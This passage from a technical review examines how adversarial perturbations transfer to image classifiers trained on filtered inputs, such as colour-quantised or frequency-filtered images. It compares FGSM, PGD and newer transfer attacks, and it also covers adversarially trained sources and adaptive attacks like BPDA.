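Further evidence that perturbations depend on scale comes from an attack that randomly resizes the image while computing the gradient, like the DIM attack in the frequency experiments. Zhang and Gao transferred examples from a 101-layer ResNet to a 50-layer one at a radius of 4/255. The target's accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 54.7% under an ordinary iterative attack and 38.4% under the resizing attack. This suggests that an ordinary perturbation is partly fitted to the exact pixel grid of its source, and that this part transfers poorly. The result doesn't measure protection by downsizing, because neither network used a filter.

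Guo and colleagues' cropping defence also changed the scale, enlarging each crop from 90 × 90 pixels to 224 × 224. They infer that attacks are sensitive to the position and scale of the perturbation. But the defence averages 30 predictions, and the network had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images, so its success can't be attributed to resizing alone.

The main evidence on networks retrained on smaller images is still the comparison by Li and colleagues and the thesis by Leibovitz, both of which found that downsizing helped.

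### Quantisation with fixed bins

The simplest quantiser divides the range from 0 to 255 into equal bins and replaces every value in a bin with the bin's midpoint. With 4 bits per colour channel there are 16 bins, each 16 wide. Rounding does not always remove a change of 8, even though that is only half a bin, because the change can move a value into the next bin.

Colour quantisation with bins 16 levels wide replaces each pixel value with the midpoint of its bin. If the original values are evenly spread within their bins, adding 8 to each value pushes half of them into the next bin. After quantisation, those values have changed by 16, the distance between two midpoints, and the rest haven't changed. The average change is still 8.

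The same holds for any change a smaller than the bin width b. A fraction a/b of the values cross an edge and move by b, so the average change is (a/b) · b = a. Quantisation adds noise because some pixels move too far and others don't move at all. The standard deviation of this noise is √(a(b − a)). The table gives the results for a change of 8.

| Bits per channel | Bin width | Values that move | Size of each move | Average change | Added noise |
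|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 50% | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 25% | 32 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 64 | 12.5% | 64 | 8 | 21 |
| 1 | 128 | 6.25% | 128 | 8 | 31 |

Quantisation noise hardly matters for a linear classifier, because it mostly cancels while the average changes add up. With 3,072 equally important values, the sum of the average changes is about 55 times the noise at 4 bits and 14 times at 1 bit. On this calculation, even severe quantisation should barely weaken FGSM.

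The calculation fails when pixel values are not evenly spread. MNIST is an extreme case, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. One-bit quantisation has a single threshold in the middle of the range, and a perturbation of 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across it, so rounding removes almost the whole perturbation.

Photographs contain flat regions, such as clear sky, where many neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value. These pixels are all about the same distance from the edge of a quantisation bin, so the same change moves either all of them into another bin or none of them. With bins 32 wide, a region with the value 112 is in the middle of the bin from 96 to 127, so quantisation removes changes of both +8 and −8. In a region with the value 124, it enlarges every change of +8 to +32 and removes every change of −8.

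At a radius of 8, quantisation removes the perturbation from a flat region if the region's value is more than 8 from both edges of its quantisation bin. About half of all possible values meet this condition at 3 bits, three quarters at 2 bits and seven eighths at 1 bit. At 4 bits, a change of 8 in at least one direction can move any value into another bin. The average perturbation over many images can stay the same, but at low bit depths the whole perturbation falls in a few regions, and in many individual images it may miss the parts that matter.

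A similar problem affects Zhang and Gao's defence, which modifies JPEG compression. JPEG splits an image into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. They calculate that a perturbation with a radius of about 1/255 changes each strength by less than 8, so they choose a rounding step of 16 to cancel it. But this works reliably only if the original strength is near a multiple of 16. If the strengths are evenly spread, a change of almost 8 alters nearly half of the rounded values. Rounding does remove the change for the many fine waves in photographs whose strengths are near zero.

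### Palettes fitted to each image

The octree method of Li and colleagues and the k-means clustering that Leibovitz used both group similar colours and replace each group with one representative colour, typically the group's average. The palette therefore depends on the attacked image, and the perturbation can change it.

Suppose a flat grey region has the value 100 and gets its own palette colour, which is the average of its pixels. The fixed quantiser has bins 16 wide.

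| Perturbation of the region | Output with fixed bins | Output with a fitted palette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 100 |
| +8 at every pixel | 104 (no change) | 108 (full change) |
| +8 and −8 at alternate pixels | 104 and 88 (half the pixels move by 16) | 100 (no change) |

In this example, the fitted palette acts as a low-pass filter within the region, keeping a uniform shift and removing the fine pattern. The fixed bins do the opposite. A 32 × 32 image reduced to 16 colours has on average 64 pixels per colour, and the average of 64 independent changes is typically an eighth the size of a single change. Unlike a blur, the palette can keep sharp edges between regions of different colours, which may help the network as much as the averaging does.

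In real images, a small change to a pixel in a smooth transition between two palette colours can move it from one group to the other, which changes its value by the full distance between the two colours. The octree also divides the cube of possible colours at fixed places before it merges anything, and its first division runs through the middle of the range. Grey values of 120 and 136 lie on opposite sides of that division, so an octree with 16 colours keeps them apart even though they differ by only 16. K-means has no fixed divisions and could merge them.

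The perturbation can also change the 16-colour palette itself by introducing new shades that replace existing ones. The effect on one region then depends on the colours elsewhere in the image, so no single percentage describes how much of a perturbation survives.

### How far do quantised inputs reduce transfer?

Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on images with 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 bits per colour channel, and another on halftone images, in which patterns of dots stand for shades. They quantised a batch of images at a time. The bins covered the range from the lowest value i_min to the highest value i_max in the batch, so for n bits the bin width was

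b = (i_max − i_min) / 2ⁿ,

and each value became the midpoint of its bin. They measured transfer between every pair of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using PGD and C&W.

Few adversarial examples from either attack transferred to the networks with 1-bit, 2-bit or halftone inputs. Networks with inputs of more than 2 bits gave less protection. The paper presents the transfer rates as heat maps, and its text describes the ranking without giving the rates. It does give the accuracies on clean images, which show how much accuracy is lost by filtering.

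| Input | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantised | 93.3% | 72.6% | 55.7% |
| 4 bits | 93.4% | 71.1% | 55.1% |
| 2 bits | 88.2% | 62.7% | 50.1% |
| Halftone | 87.0% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| 1 bit | 78.3% | 48.2% | 40.3% |

Unlike the five-filter comparison, this experiment has a control. PGD examples transferred 90% of the time between unquantised ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so separate training can't explain the low transfer to quantised networks. A smaller bias comes from counting only images that both networks classify correctly when clean. The images a 1-bit network gets right are probably easy ones, where the correct class has a larger lead for an attack to overcome.

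Ravikumar and colleagues say that 1-bit inputs improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by about 9%, which fits poorly with the rest of the paper. They don't name the attack or say whether they mean percentage points. If an ordinary target loses about 90% of its correct answers, a gain of 9 points would still leave most of the attacks successful.

The strong protection at 1 and 2 bits also contradicts the calculation for evenly spread values. Flat regions may explain part of the difference, and retraining may explain more of it. Ordinary image noise also pushes pixels across bin edges, so a network trained on coarsely quantised images has seen many such jumps and may have learned to give them little weight. Ravikumar and colleagues plotted the predictions around one image and found that 1-bit inputs moved the decision boundary farther away in most directions, though transferred attacks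 could still reach it. They did not test either explanation directly.

Adversarial examples transferred much better from the 2-bit network than to it, whereas in the frequency experiments, examples made on either low-pass or high-pass networks transferred poorly. This difference may be because 2-bit quantisation leaves some evidence at every spatial frequency, so an attack on a 2-bit network may damage the evidence that an ordinary network uses at both low and high frequencies.

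### Why bit-depth reduction looked weak on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict on quantisation. They reduced ImageNet images to 3 bits and tested the filter in three ways:

- They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and quantised the adversarial examples before classification. Other transformations, such as cropping, stood out as the effective ones.
- They trained a second ResNet-50 on quantised images and gave it the same adversarial examples, quantised. Retraining improved the effectiveness of every transformation they tested dramatically, including this one.
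- They attacked the retrained network with its own gradient, computed without the quantiser, and quantised the results. Here they found bit-depth reduction to be a weak defence.

Only the second test measures transfer to a network trained on quantised images, so the unfavourable verdict and the results of Ravikumar and colleagues mostly concern different experiments. The last two tests used the same defending network and filter. When the perturbation came from the retrained network, 3-bit rounding did not remove enough of it to prevent errors, as the calculation with fixed bins would suggest. Much of the better result in the transfer test must therefore come from using a separate source network, whose perturbations were less well matched to the target. How much of this mismatch came from training on quantised images is unknown, because no second ResNet-50 was trained on unquantised images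 for comparison.

The number of colours also differs. With n bits in each of three channels, an image can contain (2ⁿ)³ different colours.

| Study | Quantiser | Colours available | Result for the retrained network under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravikumar and colleagues | 1 bit per channel | 8 | Very low transfer |
| Li and colleagues | Fitted palette | 16 | Over half of images right at 20/255 |
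| Leibovitz | Fitted palette | 20 | 58% accuracy at about 10/255, against 28% for the source |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | 2 bits per channel | 64 | Very low transfer |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 bits per channel | 512 | Much better than without retraining |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | 4 bits per channel | 4,096 | Less protection than with 1 or 2 bits |

Colour quantisation gave the clearest protection at 64 colours or fewer. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a choice of 4,096 colours restricts it very little. Guo and colleagues' 3-bit setting, which allows 512 colours, lies between the depths that clearly worked and those that gave less protection.

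The studies also used different datasets, attacks and measures, and only Ravikumar and colleagues varied the bit depth within one experiment. A fitted palette probably represents an image more accurately with the same number of colours, because it leaves out shades that the image doesn't contain. Repeating the 3-bit ImageNet test with 1 and 2 bits would show whether the number of colours explains the disagreement.

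### Quantised weights are a different matter

Many papers on "quantised networks" study networks that store their weights, and sometimes their activations (the values passed between layers), with few bits. These networks receive ordinary images, so the perturbation reaches them unchanged and the calculations for quantised pixels don't apply.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre tested transfer to these networks two years before the frequency experiments, in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019). They attacked an ordinary convolutional network at a radius of 0.03, with FGSM and with 100 steps of the basic iterative method. The table gives some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

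| Network | Clean images | FGSM examples | Iterative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network, attacked directly | 89% | 12% | 7% |
| 4-bit weights | 88% | 39% | 27% |
| 1-bit weights | 88% | 38% | 28% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88% | 40% | 26% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 58% | 64% |

The iterative attack lowered the accuracy of most of these networks by about 60 points, although Bernhard and colleagues describe transfer as poor. Storing the weights with 1 bit instead of 4 made almost no difference. The gap between these networks and the source may therefore come mainly from separate training. Running the attack on a second unquantised network would have tested this. Only the network with 1-bit weights and activations clearly resisted the iterative attack, losing 15 points.

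They propose two causes. The first is that quantisation can map a clean and a perturbed activation to the same value, which cancels the perturbation's effect inside the network. They also cite earlier work showing that quantisation can enlarge the perturbation, as it does for pixels near the edge of a bin. The second is poor gradient alignment, since the loss gradients of networks with different bit depths were nearly perpendicular, especially when one network had 1-bit weights and activations.

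The network with rounded activations was also a very poor source of adversarial examples. Its iterative examples lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only from 89% to 88%, and even the network they were made on still classified 66% of them correctly. Rounding the activations makes the loss flat in some places and abrupt in others, so its gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. By contrast, Ravikumar and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better from networks with 2-bit inputs than to them. They also quantised weights and activations, and found no consistent pattern across datasets and network designs.

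## How do the attack radius and the choice of FGSM or PGD change the transfer?

Transfer becomes more likely as the attack radius grows, whether or not the target network was trained on filtered images. A filter usually raises the radius an attacker needs rather than stopping the attack. The choice between FGSM and PGD has a less predictable effect. FGSM transferred better than PGD in two ImageNet studies but worse on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The step sizes, which affect how large a PGD perturbation becomes, also differed.

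### A threshold for each image

Let m be the target network's lead on an image, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. Suppose that every extra 1/255 of attack radius lowers this lead by a fixed amount k, the effective slope. With ε counted in steps of 1/255, the lead after the attack is m − kε, so the prediction changes when

ε > m / k.

For FGSM and a linear filter, k comes from the earlier product sign(s)·Wᵀg, if g is redefined to measure how fast the lead falls instead of how fast the loss rises.

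If an image has a lead of 4 and a slope of 0.5, the attack succeeds at any radius above 8/255. If a filter halves the slope to 0.25 and leaves the lead at 4, the attack still works, but the radius it must exceed doubles to 16/255. Only a filter that reduces the slope to zero or below would stop the attack at every radius.

The images in a test set have different leads. In the invented example below, the leads range from 0 to 8. A lead of 4 is the most common, and the frequency falls evenly to zero on both sides. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassifies.

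| Radius (in 1/255) | No filter, slope 0.5 | Filter that halves the slope | Filter that halves the slope and lowers every lead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 28.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% | 71.9% |
| 24 | 100% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curves are S-shaped because few images have very small or very large leads. Halving the slope doubles the curve's width. The filter's benefit therefore depends on the attack radius. It is 9 points at 4/255, 59 points at 12/255, and zero at 32/255. The 22 transformations that Meng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 differed most under their strongest attack, which is consistent with the part of the curve where the gap is still growing.

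A filter that also lowers the leads makes the network worse at small radii and better at large ones. If the filter lowers every lead by c and reduces the slope from k to k′, the two curves cross at ε = c / (k − k′), which is 4/255 in the table. This could explain why Leibovitz's edge-filtered networks did worse than his original network at very small radii but slightly better at moderate ones.

### Measured curves

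Ravikumar and colleagues counted how many images transferred between pairs of CIFAR-10 networks at 20 values of ε. The counts rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and a curve of the form

N(ε) = a(1 − e^(bε))

described them fairly well. Here a is the number of images that the curve approaches at large radii, and b is negative. This curve rises at every radius but has no slow start, so it isn't S-shaped.

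The threshold model gives exactly this formula if the thresholds m/k follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. Either many CIFAR-10 images have very small thresholds, or the slow start lies below the smallest radii tested. A filter that halved every slope would halve b and leave a unchanged.

Ravikumar and colleagues fitted each curve to only four radii. The typical error ranged from 13 to 661 images across eight pairs of networks. It was at most 47 images for one pair with an unquantised source and a target with 1-bit inputs. A smooth rise therefore also describes transfer to at least one filtered network, although the error may be small only because few images transferred.

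They report that the curves for different pairs cross, so a ranking at one radius can reverse at another. They also argue that a measurement at one radius is enough to compare networks because the curve always rises, but that doesn't follow, since rising curves can cross.

The transfer rate doesn't have to rise with the radius either, because it is one rising count divided by another. If both counts follow the fitted formula, the rate rises only when the target's count levels off more slowly than the source's. Kurakin and colleagues observed such a rise on ImageNet, between two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights. When they doubled the radius from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, and the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. FGSM's transfer rate between these copies was 56–58% at 16/255, so it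 must have been below about 49% at 8/255.

A larger radius barely strengthens a direct FGSM attack. In the same study, the source misclassified between 63% and 69% of FGSM images at every radius from 2/255 to 32/255. The threshold model fails here because the slope changes along the step, so one long step overshoots the points where the source is most likely to misclassify. Those points are different for the target, so a longer step can still make it misclassify more images.

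Li and colleagues' grayscale and high-pass networks could therefore be less accurate under FGSM than the directly attacked source network, even without any special weakness. Mądry and colleagues found a similar effect without a filter. Their wide CIFAR-10 network was 32.7% accurate on FGSM images made using the network itself, but only 21.3% accurate on those made using a second copy.

### What large radii confound

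At a large enough radius, an attack can destroy the content of the image. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so high accuracy at such a radius shows that the attack was weak. Mądry and colleagues describe this grey-image attack when discussing an earlier defence that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. That defence had been tested only against FGSM, which can't produce the grey image because it moves each pixel by the full radius or to the end of the range.

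Smaller radii can already erase faint detail. A perturbation of 20/255 can flatten any texture whose values stay within 20/255 of their local average. Networks that depend on that texture can then no longer use it, whether or not their gradients resemble the source network's. High-pass networks are probably more vulnerable to this, because much of a high-pass image consists of faint variations.

The errors that the noise control is meant to catch also grow with the radius. An FGSM perturbation of 20/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 4.3. As the radius grows, noise and lost detail cause a larger share of the errors, and the transfer rate approaches 100% for any filter that lets some of the perturbation through. Testing at radius zero and plotting a matching curve for random noise would show where this begins. The radius at which half of the images fool each network would also summarize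 the results better than accuracy at one fixed radius, because it measures how far the filter has shifted the curve.

### Which attack transfers better?

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that attackers without access to the target should prefer single-step attacks. They tested four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3, a version with a different activation function, and the larger Inception v4. The table averages their published figures for a radius of 16/255 over the 12 pairs of different source and target networks. The "least-likely" attack pushes the image towards the class to which the source network assigns the lowest probability.

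| Attack | Source's error rate | Transfer rate | Target's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely class | Over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The more often an attack fooled its source, the less often its successes transferred. Results from Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest the opposite. The group used two ResNets, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's, and made the examples on separately trained copies at a radius of 8/255. The figures are the target's accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

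| Source | Target | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| Narrow | Wide | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Wide | Narrow | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| Wide | Wide | 21.3% | 0.0% |

(The last PGD figure needs some caution. A direct PGD attack left the wide network with 4.1% accuracy, and a transferred attack shouldn't normally do better than that.)

PGD examples also transferred better than FGSM examples in the MNIST experiment of Liao and colleagues, by 66% to 50%. Network design can't explain the disagreement between studies, because FGSM had the higher transfer rate in the ImageNet study even between the two copies of Inception v3. The remaining possible explanations are how transfer was measured, the size of the perturbations, and how closely the source and target resemble each other.

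#### The measure

Kurakin and colleagues compute the transfer rate only over images that fool the source network. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, probably the easy ones, where the target network also scores the correct class only slightly above the others. The basic iterative method also fools the source on harder images, which lowers its transfer rate.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose each source misclassifies 22% of clean images and still misclassifies all of them after the attack. FGSM then newly fools the source on about 44% of all images, and the iterative method on 54%. Multiplying these percentages by the transfer rates gives 24% and 21% of all images, a gap of about 3 points compared with 15 points in the transfer rate. The target's error rate, which involves no selection, differs by 5 points between the two attacks.

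FGSM still has an advantage. Kurakin and colleagues also found that the correct class dropped out of the target's five highest-scoring classes for an average of 26% of FGSM images and 17% of iterative ones. In the MNIST experiment, PGD fooled the source on more images and a larger share of them transferred, so counting the transferred images widens PGD's lead.

#### The size of the perturbation

FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full attack radius, while PGD often changes values by less, because a value moves back when its gradient changes sign between steps.

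On a CIFAR-10 image, a full FGSM perturbation of 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The PGD perturbations that Ravikumar and colleagues made on ResNet18 networks had an average length of 1.41, or 81% of that maximum. An FGSM perturbation with a radius of about 6.5/255 would have the same length. On their VGG11 networks the average was 1.57, so the length of PGD perturbations also depends on the network.

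Ravikumar and colleagues used 40 steps of about 2.5/255, more than enough for each pixel to reach the limit. Other studies allow far less movement. The table compares the sum of all the steps with the radius.

| Study | Dataset | Radius | Iterative attack | Sum of steps, as a multiple of the radius | Stronger transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | 10 steps of 1.6/255 | 1 | FGSM |
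| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | 20 steps of 1/255 | 1.25 | FGSM |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 steps of 2/255 | 1.75 | PGD |

When the step sizes add up to the radius, as in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With the 20 steps of 1/255 used by Kurakin and colleagues, a pixel whose gradient signs were random would typically end up only about 4.5/255 from its original value, since √20 is about 4.5. Real gradients change sign less often than random ones, so the true figure lies between 4.5/255 and 16/255, but neither study reports it.

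FGSM therefore had larger perturbations in both ImageNet comparisons, which may explain part of its advantage. But size can't explain everything, because PGD clearly did better on CIFAR-10, where its perturbations were presumably smaller than FGSM's. The direction of PGD's perturbations must have been much more harmful to the target there.

#### Overfitting to the source network

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, though they did not test this. The two-pixel example from the beginning shows how this could happen. The source computes z = 30·x₁ + 50·|x₂ − 0.44| − 13.5 and classifies the image as "cat" when z is positive. The target computes the same score with 0.40 in place of 0.44.

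| Image | Source's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.50, 0.50) | 4.5, cat | 6.5, cat |
| FGSM (0.40, 0.40) | 0.5, cat | −1.5, dog |
| PGD (0.40, 0.46) | −0.5, dog | 1.5, cat |

PGD passed the source's low point at 0.44 and then stepped back toward it. This correction fooled the source but moved the image away from the target's low point at 0.40. FGSM made no correction, so it fooled the target but not the source. If both networks had their low point at 0.44, PGD would fool both.

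PGD should therefore transfer better than FGSM when the two networks are very similar, and lose this advantage as they become less alike. Some evidence fits this. Ravikumar and colleagues found that PGD examples transferred 90% of the time between their CIFAR-10 ResNet18 networks, and that transfer between network designs was much weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If the details of the loss differ more between ImageNet networks, corrections made on one network will help less on another.

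The best evidence comes from the 2019 test of networks with quantised weights, because every target received the same adversarial examples, with the same dataset, radius, step size and perturbation length. The iterative attack did more damage than FGSM to the networks with 4-bit weights, but less to the one with 1-bit weights and activations, whose gradients were nearly perpendicular to the other networks' gradients.

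The filtered networks of Li and colleagues may be a similar case. The three that resisted best kept at least 62.39% accuracy under PGD, but the paper reports only "over 50%" for FGSM at 20/255. If that means 50–60%, FGSM was the stronger attack, even though PGD would normally transfer better between ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the dataset used. A network trained on strongly filtered images differs from the source more than a second ordinary network does, so PGD's corrections help less against it. The FGSM perturbation is also larger, which could make FGSM the stronger attack, particularly if the filtered networks are sensitive to noise.

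If similarity is the main cause, PGD should do more damage than FGSM when the filter is mild and less when it is severe. Testing this would require a series of increasingly strong filters, with the perturbations from both attacks scaled to the same length after filtering. No published study has done this for these filters, so neither attack alone is a safe measure of how well a network trained on filtered images withstands transfer.

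### Attacks designed for transfer

FGSM and plain PGD are now weak baselines for transfer. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings on 1,000 ImageNet images, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the source. The table compares FGSM and the basic iterative method, which they call I-FGSM, with five later attacks. The last column is an average calculated from their figures for seven other ordinarily trained networks, three of them convolutional and four of them transformers or transformer hybrids.

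| Attack | How it chooses the direction | Source misclassifies | Other networks misclassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | A new gradient at each of ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum from earlier steps | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| MIG | Momentum, with gradients added up along a path from a black image | 100% | 48.4% |
| DIM | Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% |
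| MEF | Looks for regions where the loss is high all around | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| OPS | Randomly transforms the image and disturbs it, many times over | 99.8% | 96.5% |

I-FGSM transferred worst of the gradient-based attacks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The later attacks' success shows that taking many steps doesn't by itself cause weak transfer. MI-FGSM takes the same ten steps as I-FGSM, but momentum makes the direction less dependent on the gradient at any one point. Momentum also keeps the signs steadier, so pixels probably move farther from their original values, and part of the improvement may again come from the larger perturbation.

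Most of the stronger attacks average gradients over altered copies of the image or over nearby points. A direction that raises the loss for all these versions is less likely to depend on a detail of one network. Averaging takes more computation, which Wang and colleagues say papers should report.

Three of the defences in the benchmark clean the image before classifying it, though none of the targets had been trained on the filtered images discussed here. FGSM caused more errors than I-FGSM against all three. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model, the error rates were 15.8% for FGSM and 8.7% for I-FGSM. This is consistent with the idea that preprocessing removes much of what plain iteration adds. OPS reached 88.9% against DiffPure, although it was not designed for that defence.

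In the filtering experiments, Li and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, so the accuracies they report are probably higher than the same networks would achieve against a current transfer attack. Bernhard and colleagues used DIM, which is a harder test, but later attacks are much stronger.

### Training the source network on adversarial examples

The attacker can also choose how to train the source network. Two studies have conflicting findings on whether adversarial examples transfer better from an adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one.

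Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet network designs in this way and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small networks as sources and of eight larger ones as targets. They attacked 2,000 images with MIG at a radius of 16/255. The table shows the average accuracies from this test alongside those Mądry and colleagues measured for separately trained copies of their wide CIFAR-10 network.

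| Source's training | Target's training | CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | ImageNet, MIG, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.0% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 86.0% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 79.7% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.2% | 13.2% |

Both studies found that adversarially trained targets are more vulnerable to attacks from adversarially trained sources than to attacks from ordinary ones. Their results conflict for ordinary targets, against which the adversarially trained source was almost useless on CIFAR-10 but slightly better than an ordinary source on ImageNet.

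The CIFAR-10 comparison favoured the ordinary source because source and target were copies of the same network, and almost all examples transferred between them. In the ImageNet test the designs differed, so examples from an ordinary source were less likely to transfer. The radius also matters. At 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still classified half of the images correctly under a direct seven-step PGD attack, so many of the examples made on it hadn't fooled their own source. A radius of 16/255 gives the attacker more room to change the patterns that an adversarially trained network relies on.

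The strength of the adversarial training may also differ. Awad and colleagues used a method that needs less compute because it updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports that mild adversarial training makes a network a better source of transferable examples and that strong training undoes the improvement, so two studies with different training strengths could reach opposite results.

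An adversarially trained source could be a particular problem for low-pass filters. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations from such a source are mostly low-frequency, so more of the perturbation would reach the filtered network than in the experiments of Li and colleagues or Bernhard and colleagues, who used undefended sources. Whether it would also fool the filtered network depends on how sensitive that network is to low-frequency patterns, and neither study tested this with an adversarially trained source.

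## Does the protection last if the attacker allows for the filter, or if several filters are combined?

A filter protects a network much less once the attacker computes the perturbation for the filtered network. Attackers who only guess at the filter can also regain much of their lost success rate if they try enough guesses. Several filtered networks that vote together are harder to fool than one, but the published gains are modest or come from tests that were probably too weak.

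### Adversarial examples of the filtered network's own

Part of a perturbation computed on the source network consists of patterns that the filter removes. This is why the regular network's attack did not fool the low-pass network in the earlier invented example with coarse and fine evidence. That attack would have to be 1.39 times as long to bring the low-pass network's lead to zero, while an attack computed on the low-pass network itself would need only 0.83 times the original attack's length.

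The filter weakened the transferred attack but did not make the low-pass network more robust to coarse perturbations. A network trained on blurred images learns whatever features predict the label in them, including non-robust features that a small coarse perturbation can reverse.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a linear filter it needs no new method, because the gradient with respect to the unfiltered pixels is Wᵀg, where W is the filter's matrix and g is the gradient with respect to the filtered pixels. Colour quantisation is not linear and is harder to attack this way. Its output stays constant under most tiny changes to the pixels and then jumps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to choose how to change the pixels.

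BPDA, a 2018 technique that Li and colleagues use in their own tests, gives the attacker a usable gradient despite the filter. It keeps the real filter when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the filter as if it left the image unchanged. This is reasonable for quantisation with fixed bins because, when pixel values are evenly spread, a change to the input changes the output by the same amount on average.

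Guo and colleagues had argued a year earlier that a strong filtering defence should be random and have no usable gradient. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can compute a gradient through it. By their standard, the five filters compared here are poor candidates, since four are linear and none is random. BPDA makes a missing gradient a smaller obstacle than they supposed.

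### Direct attacks on retrained networks

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks that they had retrained on transformed ImageNet images. Quilting, which rebuilds an image from small patches of clean photographs, was their strongest transformation against transferred attacks. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. The third defence averages predictions over random crops.

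The table shows accuracy when the perturbation's length averaged 6% of the image's length. The attacker used an ordinary ResNet-50 in the second column and the defended network's gradient in the other three.

| Attack | Quilting, transferred attack | Quilting, own gradient | Random crops, own gradient | Total variation, own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
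| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% | 49.5% | 31.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% | 44.9% | 44.7% |
| C&W | 64.1% | 30.5% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

The transferred attacks lowered the quilting network's accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Attacks made with the network's own gradient lowered it by 30 to 39 points, six to eight times as much. Even these attacks were not adaptive, because the attacker had the network's weights but knew nothing about the quilting applied to its input images. An attacker who also allowed for quilting would probably have lowered the accuracy further.

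Bernhard and colleagues gave the attacker full access, but to networks of a slightly different kind. These networks receive ordinary images, and a penalty during training pushes them to give an image and its filtered copies the same scores:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

x_low and x_high are the low-pass and high-pass copies, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. Setting either λ to zero leaves only one penalty. The table gives the highest accuracy that any setting reached under a direct PGD attack with a radius of 0.03.

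| Dataset | One constraint | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten-class ImageNet subset | 0% | 36% |

The 41% came from a low-pass constraint at i = 6. A low-pass constraint at i = 10 gave 0%, so even on SVHN the benefit depended on i. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to which frequencies carry useful information. House numbers are recognisable from coarse patterns, and the ordinary SVHN network was already insensitive to very fine noise. The CIFAR-10 network used information from the whole spectrum.

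To test this explanation, they also trained CIFAR-10 networks with the low-pass constraint on low-pass filtered images. This is their closest direct test of a filtered network, and the best accuracy was 11%. In their transfer tests, by contrast, attacks on low-pass networks grew steadily weaker as the filter became more severe. Resistance to the regular network's perturbations was therefore a poor predictor of a low-pass network's resistance to perturbations computed on that network itself.

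Frequency constraints did improve robustness when Bernhard and colleagues combined them with adversarial training. On SVHN, accuracy under direct PGD rose from 54% to 66%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 92%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the same attack rose from 55% to 60%, and clean accuracy stayed at 84%. The CIFAR-10 gain came from a high-pass constraint, which had given no robustness on its own.

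### When the attacker has to guess

An attacker may know that a system preprocesses its input without knowing how. Two studies from 2025 tested this situation outside ordinary image classification.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, studied systems that find a face, crop the image to it and resize the crop. A network then turns the crop into a list of numbers, and two photographs match if their lists are similar enough. The attacker had the exact network but not the preprocessing. Unlike most of the filter experiments, this setup isolates the effect of preprocessing, because it involves no separately trained network.

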